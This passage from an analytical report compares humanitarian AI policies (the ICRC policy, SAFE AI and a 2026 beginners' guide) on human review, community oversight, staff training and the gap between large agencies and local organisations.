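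Edwards and colleagues, then master's students at the London School of Economics, found that many organisations had internal AI policies they would not disclose. Outsiders cannot compare an undisclosed policy with what staff do, and the people it affects cannot use it to challenge a decision.

### What the policies ask of reviewers

The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024, and its policy adviser Devidal explained the reasoning in *Trying to square the circle* (2024). McElhinney and colleagues wrote *SAFE AI* for the whole humanitarian sector. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (May 2026) is a short guide for beginners.

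| | Who reviews | With what authority | If nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC policy, as Devidal describes it | Qualified professionals review tools regularly, and a Digital Governance Board oversees compliance | The board uses the policy to oversee how staff carry it out | The ICRC should not use AI without effective safeguards |
| *SAFE AI* | A human expert judges outputs unless errors would cost little, and a separate body approves the system | The separate body can pause or stop deployment | Give the job to the closest existing body, and do not use AI if it is unclear who can stop it |
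| May 2026 guide | Someone with relevant knowledge, plus a named person accountable for each decision | The reviewer can act on the output and override it | No rule |

The ICRC's approach is the most cautious. Devidal writes that the ICRC should avoid AI that erodes its ability to meet people in person, offer an alternative to anyone who cannot or does not want to rely on AI, and have working procedures for complaints and remedies. Staehelin (2025), in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, told a conference in China that humans must always control decisions affecting people's lives, rights and dignity.

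Staehelin mentioned that the ICRC uses visual recognition to help identify missing people from photographs of documents and military identity tags. Much can depend on the reviewer here, because a false match could lead a family to believe that a living relative is dead. If no qualified person can check a match, the cautious rule would be to tell the family nothing yet, even though this prolongs their uncertainty.

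Devidal calls the policy "aspirational" and does not describe what to do if a reviewer is no longer available after a system is in use. An organisation can easily decide against using a system before launch, but once people depend on it, the promised alternative must be ready to replace it.

*SAFE AI* gives more detailed instructions. McElhinney and colleagues sort uses of AI into three tiers by risk. Summarising internal notes is in the lowest tier and takes a day or two to assess. A system that influences targeting is in the middle tier, even if people keep the final say, and typically takes one or two weeks to assess. Systems in the highest tier directly affect access to aid, protection or information, and need continuing monitoring.

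The team that builds a system must not also approve it. An agency can assign approval to an existing risk committee, ethics board or group of senior managers. This is a practical way to save money, but giving a finance committee this duty does not give it the expertise to assess a targeting model. In a group with six employees, the same people may build and approve the system.

Before using a system in either of the upper two tiers, an agency must decide who reports incidents and what would make it pause the system. Losing a reviewer could be one reason to pause. For a payment list, staff might switch to last month's checked list after two days without a reviewer. Payments would continue, but families who had arrived since that list was checked would be left out.

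The beginners' guide has the clearest advice for individual reviewers. A water engineer and a protection specialist will notice different errors, so managers should match the reviewer to the decision. Staff should be able to override an output without fear or bureaucracy, and should record every override so that others can learn from it. These last two aims can conflict. Sterz and colleagues warned that having to justify each override may discourage people from making one. A quick tick-box record would discourage them less than a written report.

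The Humanitarian Leadership Academy also asserts in the guide that acting on a flawed finding always wastes more time than checking it would have taken. That is too strong, because a backlog of checks can do more harm than a small error.

### Should affected people oversee the systems?

CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, wants more than a human in the loop. In *Community-in-the-loop*, its executive director, McElhinney, points out that the human could simply be a technical adviser at headquarters. She wants people affected by a crisis to take part in designing, deploying and overseeing the AI that affects them. They would have a right to know when AI influences a decision about them, and a way to question it and seek redress.

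Part of the argument for participation is practical, since residents may notice before staff do that a chatbot misunderstands their language, or that a list has dropped households without a certain document. McElhinney and colleagues also argue that, even if participation did nothing for accuracy, people have a right to authority over a system that affects their lives, including influence over whether it continues. *SAFE AI* makes full community involvement mandatory in the highest risk tier.

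The strength of this case depends on whether people can use that authority. Someone who relies on an agency for food may agree to a system because refusing seems dangerous, so a lack of objections at a meeting may not mean that people consent. In Bangladesh, Rohingya families lost food aid when they refused biometric registration, and in Somalia people feared reprisals if they complained about the people who took their aid.

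For a pilot project, McElhinney and colleagues consulted refugees in Kakuma, a camp in Kenya, in December 2024. One participant said refugees should be involved "because we refugees are the ones affected". But the researchers found that agencies had sometimes ignored what communities told them. They concluded that the main obstacle was unequal power between those who give and receive aid, rather than a lack of knowledge about AI. The pilot relied on years of trust built by a local organisation, FilmAid Kenya, which an agency arriving in a new emergency would not have.

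The framework partly accepts the objection. It requires agencies to pause, redesign or stop a system if they cannot reduce the risk that it will disproportionately affect people who cannot opt out. McElhinney and colleagues give dependence on aid as one reason someone might be unable to refuse. Applied strictly, this condition would rule out many systems for choosing aid recipients, including some that choose more fairly than local officials do.

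An agency can make it safer for people to refuse by guaranteeing them the same aid another way, as the ICRC's policy intends. The thefts in Congo and Somalia suggest that complaints also need to reach someone whom local staff and leaders do not control. Choosing representatives is risky because the community leaders who are easiest to reach may be the people who profit from a bad list.

Community oversight is therefore most credible as an extra source of evidence and a check on whether a system should exist. It is a poor substitute for staff who can investigate and stop an error. McElhinney warns that replacing meetings with an AI analysis of old complaints can create a false sense of participation, so agencies should avoid doing this.

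### Do aid workers have the skill and time?

The policies rely on reviewers who know enough to challenge a model. In the 2026 survey, 22% of respondents rated their AI skills as advanced and another 3% as expert. These are self-ratings, and the respondents probably have above-average digital skills. But a reviewer does not always need to understand how a model works. Someone who knows a village may be better than a data scientist at spotting a wrong list of aid recipients.

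The gap in training and written rules is clearer. Only 23% of respondents reported a formal policy, so at most 23% could have had both a policy they knew about and training from their employer. Leaders may be no better prepared. In 2025, 41% of respondents thought senior leaders made the decisions about AI, but only 21% of the 317 senior leaders surveyed reported having a policy.

The published figures do not show how long reviewers have for each case, so they cannot show whether checking is adequate. In 2025, 43% of respondents described their organisation's budget for AI as very low. Cuts to aid and staff since then have probably made it harder to pay for a second reviewer, let alone a separate oversight body.

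### Large agencies and local organisations

In 2026, 39% of respondents from UN agencies said their organisation had a formal AI policy, compared with 31% from international charities and 13% from local organisations. Yet local organisations had the highest rate of daily AI use.

The gap in training was much smaller. In 2025, 38% of respondents from local groups and 33% from international charities reported no training. Money and size do not guarantee that staff learn to use AI well. Training also varied among UN agencies, where a third of respondents said that fewer than a quarter of their colleagues had received any, while 17% said that more than half had.

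Local staff have some advantages as overseers. They are close to the people receiving aid, and respondents from local groups expressed the strongest concerns about bias and data misuse. These respondents also seemed more willing than staff of large agencies to discuss their experiments with AI. But McElhinney and colleagues note that local groups often hold the most detailed data about communities and have the least capacity to protect it.

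*SAFE AI* bases its requirements on risk rather than an organisation's size. This is fair to recipients, who deserve the same protection whoever provides the aid, but it means that a small group using a model to help choose recipients must do much the same checks as a UN agency. If donors demand those checks without paying for them, small groups will probably fill in the forms without doing a real review.

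An international partner could lend the group a reviewer, but if that partner also funds the group, local staff may hesitate to admit mistakes. Several local organisations could instead share a reviewer whom a donor pays under a fixed contract. The reviewer would have authority to pause any member's system, and a deputy in another town would step in if the reviewer lost connection.
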